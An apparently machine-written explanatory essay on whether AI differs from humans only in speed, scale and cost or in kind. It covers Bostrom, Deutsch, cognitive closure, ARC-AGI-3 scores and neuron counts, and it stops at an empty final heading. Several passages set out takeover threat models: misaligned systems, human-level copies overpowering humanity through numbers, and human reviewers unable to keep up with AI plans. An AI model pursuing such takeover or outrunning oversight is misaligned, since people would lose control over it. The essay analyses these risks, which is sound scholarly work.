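# Practical and fundamental differences between humans and AI, and what they predict about transformative AI

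## The distinction and the argument built on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work for which people use their minds, such as writing, programming, proving theorems or planning. For about as long as the field has existed, people in it have asked what would happen if these systems matched humans at all such work, and many think the result could be dangerous. Some think so because they expect machines that will think in ways no human can. Others expect machines that think roughly as people do, but faster, in far more copies, with more memory and at lower cost, and they consider this dangerous enough. The disagreement reflects a distinction between two ways one mind can differ from another.

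A difference between two minds is fundamental if one can do something that the other could never do, however much time, help or paper it had. No amount of patient teaching will enable a chimpanzee to do algebra. DragonGod, in *Why do people think humans are stupid*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that chimpanzee society would never solve such problems either, unless chimpanzees evolved into something smarter. A difference is practical if both minds can do the thing, but at different speed, scale, reliability or cost. A clerk with pencil and paper can do every sum that a pocket calculator does, but takes longer and makes more mistakes.

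Practical differences can be enormous. A clerk who did one sum a minute and never slept would need about 1,900 years to do a billion sums, while an ordinary computer processor does a billion simple operations in about a second. The difference is still practical, because the clerk could do all the sums given enough time. One participant in the LessWrong discussion made the same point about AI, that calling an advantage "quantitative" does not make it mostly harmless. Another asked a harder question: before humans used language to take over the world, what could an observer have pointed to as evidence that it differed in kind from anything apes have? The distinction is clearly defined, but people may not know until late whether a particular difference is practical or fundamental.

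### Terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends only on effects, so a system could meet it by doing a very large amount of ordinary work.

Default development means that companies and governments build and deploy AI under current commercial and national incentives, without a large coordinated change of course. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes the present situation as a race among a handful of very large private companies towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly meaning AI at or above human level.

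Human-level AI is AI that can do any intellectual task a skilled person could do remotely at a computer, roughly as well. This definition doesn't specify cost. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a guide for an online group studying a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes a machine that does the tasks as well as a human at any price from one that does them as well for the cost of hiring a human. The two have very different social consequences.

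The leading AI systems of 2026 are built around language models, programs that read and write text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. A model's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it has learned. Training is the long and expensive process that produces the weights once, and inference is any later use of them, such as answering a question. Because the weights are numbers in files, anyone who has the files can duplicate them exactly. A copy is one running instance of a model, and many copies can run at once from the same weights.

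### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the debate's vocabulary. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes his definition of a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition leaves open how such an intellect outperforms humans, and Bostrom distinguished three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a later guide from the same reading group, summarises.

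A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. This is a practical difference by definition, because a human with enough extra time could do the same things.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or group. It does best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and adding members or organising them better can improve it. It is less obvious that one human could match it given more time, but the reading-group guide contains an argument that this is so. A single very fast mind can do the parts one after another and doesn't need to communicate with other members, so it should manage anything that a comparable group can. The guide considers one possible exception, the variety of knowledge and approaches in a group, and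 answers that a single fast mind could also vary its approach from one hour to the next. If this is right, a fast enough mind could do whatever a collective superintelligence can, and so could a human with enough time. In any case, large companies and governments already outperform any individual, even though no member has thoughts beyond human ability.

Quality superintelligence is the disputed form. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom explained the idea by comparing it to the gap between humans and other animals, and to the gap between people with and without a certain cognitive capacity. The animal analogy suggests a fundamental difference. The guide's summary is weaker because it refers to tasks that humans cannot carry out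 "in practice".

Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, mostly supports the weaker reading too. Most of its ten entries are differences of degree: faster components, more of them, greater reliability, easy duplication, shared memories. Two come closer to a difference of kind. A larger working memory might let a machine grasp at once relationships that humans "can only fumblingly handle via plodding calculation". New mental modules might serve engineering or business strategy as the human visual system serves sight, where people now rely on "clunky general-purpose cognition". But in both cases humans can still do the task, if slowly and awkwardly. Showing a fundamental gap would take stronger evidence, which Bostrom did not claim to have; he thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for people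 to form an intuitive sense of what a superintelligence could do. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* also complains that Bostrom never gives much space to what intelligence is and uses three different conceptions of it through the book. Without a settled definition, it is hard to say what would count as a qualitatively better intelligence. Whether the gap is fundamental then depends on universality, the claimed property of a mind that can in time learn anything that any other mind can learn.

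Writers also disagree about whether speed alone can make a system superintelligent. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the idea that intelligent machines will design still more intelligent ones, stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. He reserves "superintelligence" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A brilliant engineer's mind running at a thousand times normal speed is therefore a superintelligence for Bostrom but not for Chalmers, even if they agree on every fact about it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, instead defines a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. This definition compares the system with something that already exists, and a large enough set of well-coordinated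 copies of an AI might meet it without any new kind of thought.

Bostrom added that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do immediately, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. A collection of fast human-level systems might therefore produce a quality superintelligence, if such a thing is possible. So even someone who doubts that practical differences are dangerous in themselves has reason to care about what they could lead to.

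### The argument in five premises

Chalmers numbered the premises of his argument so that readers could see exactly what an opponent has to deny. The argument from practical differences is numbered here for the same reason, and the fifth line is its conclusion.

1. AI can match human thought in kind.
2. It will be faster, remember more, copy freely and cost less per mind.
3. These advantages add up to power that rivals humanity's.
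4. By default, its aims or its use will not be reliably what people want.
5. Therefore default development is dangerous.

The five premises assume AI that is human-level in kind and rely on quantity, so they don't require a quality superintelligence. Chalmers' argument, by contrast, goes from human-level AI to AI that surpasses every human, and then to AI that surpasses humans as humans surpass mice.

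Premise 1 requires only that a machine can do human intellectual work at some price, however high. Premise 2 adds that the price falls. Both may well come true at about the same time, because computers already differ from people in memory and speed. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* cautions that using human intelligence as the yardstick obscures these differences. A machine that had only just caught up with people at the task machines do worst would be far ahead of them at many others. Genewein and colleagues collect recent examples of such speed, including an AI-driven project that moved Bun, a 500,000-line piece of software, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Human programmers know how to do that work, but nobody would expect a few of them to finish it that quickly.

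Premise 3 is the step from quantity to power, and the one with common-sense reasons both for and against it. A million extra skilled workers would certainly change a country. Yet a commenter on the reading-group guide observed that the world may have a thousand or ten thousand times as many composers as eighteenth-century Vienna, with better training, and does not have a thousand Mozarts. Some goals also depend on more than thinking. Genewein and colleagues warn that even systems far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and would not be certain to cure ageing or restore the climate.

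Under premise 4, harm can come from misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, or from people who use an obedient system for ends that most others would reject. The premise needs separate support because power does not imply bad aims. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the argument from superintelligence to risk works only if great intelligence does not bring benevolence with it, and that philosophers in the Kantian tradition have held that a more rational being would also understand morality better and act on it more reliably. Bostrom's opposing "orthogonality thesis" is that intelligence and goals vary independently. The Kantian view is less reassuring about human-level AI, since many intelligent people behave badly.

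"Dangerous" in the conclusion means that serious harm is a real prospect unless the course changes, not that disaster is certain. At the extreme, this harm includes takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. The "default" has to include the safety work that companies do for ordinary reasons, such as keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits, and anyone making the argument must show that this work is not enough. If default development meant whichever path ends badly, premise 5 would be true by definition. Chalmers noted a similar problem when he qualified each of his steps with "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, lack of motivation, and active prevention. If a defeater were anything that stops the outcome, he wrote, the conclusion would be close to trivial.

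### Two views of where the danger starts

The fundamental-gap view is that AI becomes dangerous only once it can think of things that people cannot. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar model. In its scenario of sudden loss of control, the hazard is the superintelligent capability itself. The AI then makes bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. The precautions therefore come early, with developers either stopping before models reach dangerous levels of automated research or making sure that a model shares human preferences before it becomes superintelligent. The paper notes that people who discuss this kind of risk put less effort into concrete scenarios, which makes sense if the decisive plan is one that no human could have thought of.

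Sceptics can hold the fundamental-gap view as easily as pessimists and draw the opposite conclusion from it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies to one sceptic, Fearon, who asks how anyone can define something that by hypothesis we cannot currently conceive of, and seems to discount the threat for that reason. The paper answers that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. This shows that something inconceivable can be dangerous, but not that this particular threat exists. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, go further and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They are also calm because they expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, since adoption is slow. That objection to premise 3 does not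 depend on any view about superintelligence.

On the practical-differences view, premises 1 to 4 are enough, and the question of a fundamental gap can stay open. Fearon's objection then doesn't apply, since a company with a hundred thousand tireless copies of a good engineer is easy to conceive of. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that if an AI becomes powerful enough to destroy us, it will not matter whether its advantage was qualitative or quantitative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists "Superintelligence Is Required" among common objections. In the most direct version of the view, human-level systems overpower humanity through numbers and speed. In a less dramatic version, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either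 change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production. Mass-producing minds causes this problem even if none of them is cleverer than a voter.

*An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* argues that human-level AI poses a problem whether or not it works internally as humans do. If it does, it can scale up very fast, because minds of that sort are easy to multiply on computers. If it doesn't, people cannot use their familiarity with human minds to tell what it is thinking or trying to do. The first case is less troubling by itself, because a system that worked like a human might also have aims that people could recognise and correct. The argument for that case therefore still needs premise 4.

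The two views differ on when danger begins. Someone who holds the fundamental-gap view should expect a safe period, perhaps a long one, in which human-level AI spreads through the economy and causes only familiar kinds of trouble. Danger would begin later, at a threshold, perhaps abruptly. On the practical-differences view, danger begins at around human level and possibly sooner, because a system that matches people only at software can still do software work in a million copies. The danger then grows as the number of copies rises, prices fall, and people connect the systems to more things. Someone who holds this view should also expect smaller incidents before larger ones.

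The two views also differ on how human oversight would fail. If the gap is fundamental, a reviewer could not follow the machine's plan even with unlimited time. If it is practical, the reviewer could follow every step but would run out of time, a shortage that money, delay or trustworthy AI assistants might relieve. As a rough test, a working design that specialists still could not understand after years of study would support the fundamental-gap view. Serious harm from systems whose every action was within an ordinary specialist's competence would support the practical-gap view.

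Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that more advanced models may need much more computing power, and that developers may spend the new capacity on research, so the saving could be smaller. But if premise 3 is right and practical advantages add up to power, a model becomes more dangerous every year after its release even if nobody improves it.

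## Whether any mind could think what humans cannot

Many people who deny a fundamental gap between humans and AI rely on a mathematical result from the 1930s about what a person can calculate by following rules. Nobody disputes the result, but it covers only calculation, and it would have to cover understanding as well to rule out such a gap.

### Turing's universal machine

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person doing a calculation to a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape, divided into squares, that serves as the person's paper. He limited the number of states because human memory is limited. The machine reads one square at a time. The symbol on that square and the machine's current state determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it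 enters next. One of his example machines uses four states to print 0 and 1 alternately forever. In the first state it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it only moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first. It leaves every other square blank for rough notes.

The rules of such a machine fit in a table, and Turing showed how to write any of these tables as one whole number. A second machine can then store the first machine's table on its own tape and look up every step. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reproduces his announcement of this universal machine, "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". Apart from its finite memory, an ordinary computer is a universal machine, so it can run a spreadsheet or a chess program without any change to its parts. Any two universal machines can calculate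 the same things, given enough time and tape.

A patient person with enough paper can also follow any such table, including one that describes an AI. A language model produces each token by doing arithmetic with its weights, roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model that uses 100 billion weights does about 200 billion sums per token. The clerk who took 1,900 years to do a billion sums would need about 380,000 years to produce the same token as the model.

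Turing proved that his universal machine can do what any Turing machine can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes as a myth the idea that he proved it can simulate any machine. He also argued, without claiming a mathematical proof, that Turing machines can do everything a person can work out by rote with pencil and paper, given unlimited time, patience and paper. This is the Church–Turing thesis, and it places no limit on other kinds of machine. The encyclopedia describes an imaginary machine that does each step in half the time of the step before, so it completes infinitely many steps in a finite time and can answer questions that no Turing machine can. If physics allowed an AI like this, no person working by rote could imitate it. But the AI systems of 2026 run on ordinary digital processors, and a person working by rote could in principle reproduce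 everything they do.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, extended the idea from calculations to physical objects. In 1985 he proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that could be realized with finite means. According to the encyclopedia, this is a completely different claim from Turing's. Deutsch regards his principle as a deep property of the laws of physics. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he concludes that AGI must be possible, because a brain is a physical object and so a program could emulate it.

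Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other, so human brains "can think anything that AGIs can". In his view, only speed and memory could limit people, and technology can equalise both.

The premise that all thinking is computation doesn't follow from Turing's work. *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) examined the most prominent attempts to derive it from the Church–Turing thesis and found them unsound. Piccinini treats the premise as an empirical hypothesis about the mind, which may be true but needs its own evidence.

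In a podcast interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*, Deutsch divided the argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he argued that even if some mental ability depended on a special part of the brain that other minds have and people lack, that part would only receive and send signals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. On software, he argued that people are universal explainers, meaning that with good enough hardware they can explain anything that anyone can explain.

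The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's main argument, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, that no mind could understand anything humans cannot. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means a qualitative lack, Deutsch takes him to be claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

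The second half of this reply is weak, because a world that some minds can explain and humans cannot is still explicable. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but that does not imply anything supernatural. Deutsch has to answer that humans made a jump to universality that chimpanzees did not, and that there is no higher level. But he calls it a guess that every true AI would be a universal explainer, and he allows that other levels of universality are conceivable.

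Patel pressed Deutsch on the differences between people. Between 21% and 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national adult literacy survey, which means they cannot do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have devised the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thinks they could learn to understand it. He argues that a difference this common cannot be a hardware fault and must come from what people have learned and want to learn. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel answered that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, which suggests a hardware difference. Deutsch replied that some unmeasured factor, perhaps how adults treat a child at around the age of four, might account for the correlation, but he offered no evidence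 for this. The twin results don't refute universality either, because the twins could have inherited the speed at which they learn.

Deutsch also calls it a fallacy to worry that AGIs will run on ever better hardware, since the same technology will accelerate human thought. Patel doubted that anyone can expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, which is the more important objection here. An AI company can install faster chips next year, and the practical difference will remain in full until somebody can do the same for a brain. Deutsch does not think that universality makes AGIs safe, either. He writes that they could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and puts his hope in giving them full rights and a place in an open society.

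### DragonGod's version

DragonGod's posts on LessWrong compare whole societies, which avoids the problem of individual differences. DragonGod cannot find anything useful that a superintelligence could do but human civilisation never could, in the way that rockets and aeroplanes are beyond chimpanzee society. The superintelligence seems only to achieve the same things sooner. DragonGod counts a problem as within human reach if civilisation could solve it in the lifetime of the universe without building human-level AI. Without the condition about AI, the claim would be empty, since people could "solve" any problem by building a machine to solve it.

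DragonGod suspects that the step from chimpanzees to humans was like the step from a finite automaton to a Turing machine, and that there is no further step to take. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no tape to use as extra memory. It cannot check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long expression match, because it may run out of states to keep count with. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape and can do this easily. This difference is fundamental and provable. But giving a Turing machine a second tape, or making it faster, does not let it eventually solve any more problems.

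An ant's nervous system might also be a universal computer in the technical sense, but nobody expects ants to understand much. DragonGod answers that universality is a property of the learning software. People, unlike ants, can learn how a Turing machine works, and a person invented it.

DragonGod still accepts that AI could have a far larger working memory, better recall and a longer attention span than people. It could also think faster, though DragonGod warns that the ratio between a processor's clock rate and a neuron's firing rate is a poor guide to speed of thought. Above all, it could follow many lines of thought at once. Such a mind might learn millions of subjects in parallel and notice connections between them that no specialist would see. It would be like a large team whose members shared all their thoughts without having to put them into words. DragonGod accepts that it might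 quickly solve problems that would take human scientists centuries, and even that parallel thought might give it abstractions qualitatively different from ours. Someone who accepts the whole argument can therefore still expect AI to be overwhelmingly more capable than people in any period that matters to them.

### Objections to universality

The earlier objection was that nobody could have recognised language in advance as a difference in kind. Another participant made it more specific by asking which part of DragonGod's argument a chimpanzee could not have made shortly before humans appeared, when comparing itself with an ant. The chimpanzee could have noted that it learns and uses tools, and that a cleverer animal would presumably just do these things better. DragonGod would reply that the chimpanzee was wrong because chimpanzees are not universal, so the argument depends on what "universal"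 means.

Nobody has precisely defined universality for learning. Turing could prove theorems about his machine because he had specified it completely. DragonGod's working definition, like the one given earlier, refers to whatever other minds can learn, so we would have to know what that is before we could check whether humans qualify. One critic compared this to systems for writing numbers. A notation that can express every whole number is universal in a sense, but it can't express fractions, and a notation for fractions can't express every real number. People who knew only whole numbers would think their system was complete.

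If universality begins at a sharp threshold, that threshold presumably lies at some level of intelligence, and one participant asked DragonGod to name the IQ. If there is no sharp threshold and some people are more universal than others, a machine might be more universal than any person. DragonGod thinks nearly everyone could understand even a leading mathematician's theorems, given enough time, motivation and help from experts, and attributes exceptions to damage. This could be tested by having average adults study one theorem for decades, but nobody has done so.

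*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, doubts that humans are general thinkers. It argues that people do well when a problem comes in a form that suits human learning, but would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated Turing machine chosen at random. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do that, which seems right, so the example doesn't separate humans from other minds. Another comment, which is harder to answer, suggests that people may learn a new subject by mapping it on to something their brains already handle well, such as space or social life. Someone with a few extra built-in domains could then develop ways of thinking unfamiliar to everyone else, and might seem superintelligent. Still, people already translate between domains, for instance when they draw a graph to turn a table of numbers into a shape. It is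 unknown whether every subject can be translated into a form that suits humans.

DragonGod agrees that some concepts are too large for anyone to hold in working memory, but thinks paper and computers solve the problem. They solve the storage problem, but a person can still take in only a few notes at a time, and may never reach an insight that depends on seeing hundreds of parts together. Players of the board game Go already face something like this when they ask why a program chose one move over another. Sometimes the only available answer is that its network rates the move more highly, and a player could check every multiplication behind that rating without finding a reason.

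The most serious problem for the argument from Turing is that carrying out a procedure is different from understanding it. In the discussion of Deutsch, one critic wrote that with unlimited time and paper he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, whose values soon become too large to write down in practice, but he would still have no sense of the result. He suggested that understanding something means forming opinions about it and fitting it into a wider picture of the world. The clerk who spends 380,000 years computing a token would likewise have no idea why the model produced that word. Following the same steps also doesn't make two minds alike. In Searle's (2002) example, a person and a digital computer do long division by exactly the same algorithm, but only the person does it consciously.

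Defenders of Deutsch replied that he never equated computing with explaining, and he does treat them separately in the passages from his book. If they are separate, though, Turing's result supports only the claim about computing. The claim that people can explain everything is a philosophical conjecture that no theorem supports.

Another critic imagined teaching his kindergarten self the group theory used in semiconductor physics. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols, but he would not have known what they were for, and if he forgot a rule he could not have worked it out again. The example partly counts against Deutsch, as the critic intended, but the same child did later understand the subject, after growing up and years of schooling. Deutsch's position requires only that some such path exist for every idea, and his critics haven't produced an idea without one.

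### Cognitive closure

Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and he saw no reason for humans to be free of such limits. His main example was whatever feature of the brain produces consciousness. Introspection gives people knowledge of their consciousness but not of their brains, and observing brains reveals only tissue and signals. McGinn argued that no concept people could form from either source would connect consciousness to the brain. He considered the feature natural, and thought another kind of mind might find it simple. If his account is coherent, Deutsch is wrong to say that a qualitative limit on human thought implies anything supernatural.

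Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry replied in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They distinguish being unable to represent a truth from being unable to find it intuitive. Nobody can picture what quantum mechanics describes, but physicists can write the theory down, test it and build lasers with it. They argue that McGinn shows at most that humans cannot find certain truths intuitive. People have also never had to rely on their brains alone, since mathematics, instruments, analogies and each other's work help them understand more.

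If a machine discovered a theory that humans could state and test but never found intuitive, they could still use it and check a machine's design against it, although the checking might be slow and unpleasant. Oversight would fail for a fundamental reason only if people could not even represent what the machine was doing. McGinn's own example, consciousness, gives little reason to expect that. People have not solved the problem, but this doesn't prove that they can't, and nobody has shown that a machine would do better. Even if some subjects are closed to humans, understanding them might not give a machine power over the physical world.

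As things stand, a fundamental gap above humans is possible but unsupported by any example.

### What machines are said to lack

Other people think instead that humans can do something that machines, or at least current machines, cannot. If they are right, the argument from practical differences fails at premise 1.

Deutsch also holds a version of this view. He expects a true AGI to be a person with the same range as any other, but he thinks present AI is not on the way to it. In his 2019 essay he argued that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design had come from confining them more narrowly to promising moves. A chess program cannot consider playing for the most interesting position or refusing to play, as an AGI could, because its designers have excluded these options. More recently The Spectator Australia quoted him as saying that existing large language models are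 "not the way to achieve" AGI. In The Decoder's *true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, whereas a language model turns prompts into output. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test in which a future model solves quantum gravity and explains why it picked that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

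The point about narrowing fits chess programs better than language models, which use one set of weights to translate, write software and discuss physics. The ability to choose one's own problems may be important to being a person, but the earlier definition of human-level AI does not include it, so a system that did every task people gave it would satisfy premise 1 even if it never chose a task itself.

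Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects machines to surpass people eventually, but not through large language models. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) reports his current position that these models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that a system trained to predict text does not acquire an adequate model of the physical world, and so cannot reliably predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. He favours systems that learn such models from video and other sensory data. If he is right, premise 1 will come true later and through a different kind of system, and premises 2 to 5 will apply to that system instead.

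Claims about what machines lack have a poor record as forecasts. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from early 2024, Aaronson describes how people treated chess as the height of human insight until a computer beat the world champion, then moved on to Go and then to the International Mathematical Olympiad. He bet $100 that AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2026, and in July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. Aaronson also objects to dismissing language models as "just a" predictor of the next token. When someone wrote that GPT only seems to interpret and seems to learn, he replied that it will then only seem to change civilisation. The argument that AI is dangerous depends on whether a machine can outperform people, which it could do whether or not it truly thinks.

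He then proposed that AI of the current type will, within years, match the best humans in any contest with objective rules and enough examples of play to learn from. He excluded contests built specifically to tell humans from machines.

### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) denies that there is a single scale on which machines rank above or below people. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, so equally plausible formulas could give the same system very different scores. The paper builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that most adults find basic. Chilson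 and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", and they expect AI to stay strange, without passing through a phase in which its abilities are like a person's overall.

One of their examples concerns programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet the program confidently mislabels it. Critics took this as proof that the programs understand nothing, but later experiments indicated that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that humans cannot see. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. The example also suggests that machines can perceive things people can't, though human researchers were still able to discover these features by experiment.

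Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that we can't infer much about a system's general abilities from a strange failure or an excellent score on one type of task. They also think people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and machine architectures differ. That may be true, but those advantages would hardly matter if a system outperformed people at everything needed to run an economy or win a war. We could then tell that the system was ahead without comparing it with people on a single scale.

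The 2014 post uses a toy model to show how an uneven system could be more powerful than a balanced one. It scores an intelligence from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, and multiplies the three scores to get its power. A balanced system with 10 on each has a power of 1,000. One with 100 for social ability and 5 for each of the others has a power of 2,500. If the two are equally hard to build, the uneven one gives more power for the same effort, even though multiplication penalises weaknesses heavily. The scores are invented, and the result depends on the assumption about effort. But the model gives a reason to take AI seriously before it matches people at everything.

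### ARC-AGI-3

In 2026 a supposed difference in kind between humans and AI disappeared quickly enough to serve as a test case. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a player into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March. It was reasonable then to see this as an ability that people have and machines lack, since learning to handle a new situation from scratch is close to what many people mean by intelligence.

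In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7%. The foundation used its standard harness, the software that passes the game to a model and the model's moves back to the game, so this is the figure to compare with other models' scores. Within six months the best score had risen by a factor of about 125. If the low score in March had reflected a fundamental inability, no later model of the same broad type should have improved so much. The result also goes further than Aaronson's rule, which exempted contests designed to separate humans from machines.

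On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which included OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. So most of the remaining shortfall disappeared when the model's context was managed better. Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was, and something similar seems true of GPT-6 Astra. Its weakness on the standard harness looks like a practical memory limit, but a score that depends so much on the surrounding software is also a reason for caution about what the model can do unaided.

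On the like-for-like measure, the model still fell well short of people. Developers knew from March what sort of game to prepare for and could have trained their models on similar ones, so part of the gain may not carry over to situations that are new in other ways. The foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and LeCun could accept every score and still maintain that playing these games is far from acting in the physical world. The benchmark also cannot detect abilities that humans lack, because people solve every environment in it and a machine can at most match them.

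## What separated humans from other apes

The step from ape to human is the one known case in which a fairly modest difference between minds led to a vast difference in power. Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor about 6 million years ago. There are now more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, which survive mainly where people leave them enough forest. Both sides of the argument about AI cite this case. If humans gained their power from slightly better brains, slightly better machines might take it from them. But if the power came from knowledge that people pass on to each other, greater intelligence might give a machine much less of an advantage.

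### Counting the cells

Textbooks long said that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, the cells that process signals. Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that none of the senior neuroscientists she asked could name a source for that figure. Her laboratory estimates the number of cells by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid of free-floating cell nuclei. The counts showed that brain mass increases with the number of neurons at different rates in different groups of mammals. In rodents, it grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. In primates the exponent is about 1.06, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 11 times as heavy. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain of 35 kg, nearly four times as heavy as a blue whale's.

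The primate rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a brain of 1.5 kg. Human brains of that weight have about 86 billion, so in this respect the human brain is an ordinary, though large, primate brain. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, so humans have about three times as many as chimpanzees. The gap is smaller in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles planning, language and much of perception. According to the review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, humans have roughly twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, or about 8 billion more, with the same layers and the same proportions of cell types.

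Herculano-Houzel concludes that humans probably differ from other animals in how far their abilities extend and how those abilities combine, "not qualitatively". Because neurons work in combination, she expects ability to rise much faster than the number of neurons, possibly with a threshold. A gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a human about three times as many as a gorilla, but she thinks the second tripling may have mattered far more than the first.

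If she is right, a merely quantitative difference in hardware gave humans abilities that chimpanzees lack entirely, such as the ability to learn algebra. The alarming implication for AI is that developers can make a model three times larger in one generation, and the larger model might have abilities that the previous one showed no sign of. Someone who believes that AI will have only practical advantages in hardware could therefore still expect a fundamental difference in ability.

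However, the threshold is speculative, and neuron counts explain less when other animals are included. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and fewer than 6 billion were in the cortex. This suggests that only cortical neurons should be compared, but *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the usual human figure. The whale and human figures come from different counting methods, so they may not be comparable.

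The human figures are also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asks whether anyone knows the total, while Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the figure against complaints about sample size and method. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages range from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons. Within each study, some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others, or more. Part of that spread must be measurement error, but ordinary people still seem to differ from each other in cortical neuron count by about as much as the average person differs from a chimpanzee. This is hard to explain if neuron count alone determines cognitive ability. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying a rule that holds between species to individuals.

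### The narrow range of human ability

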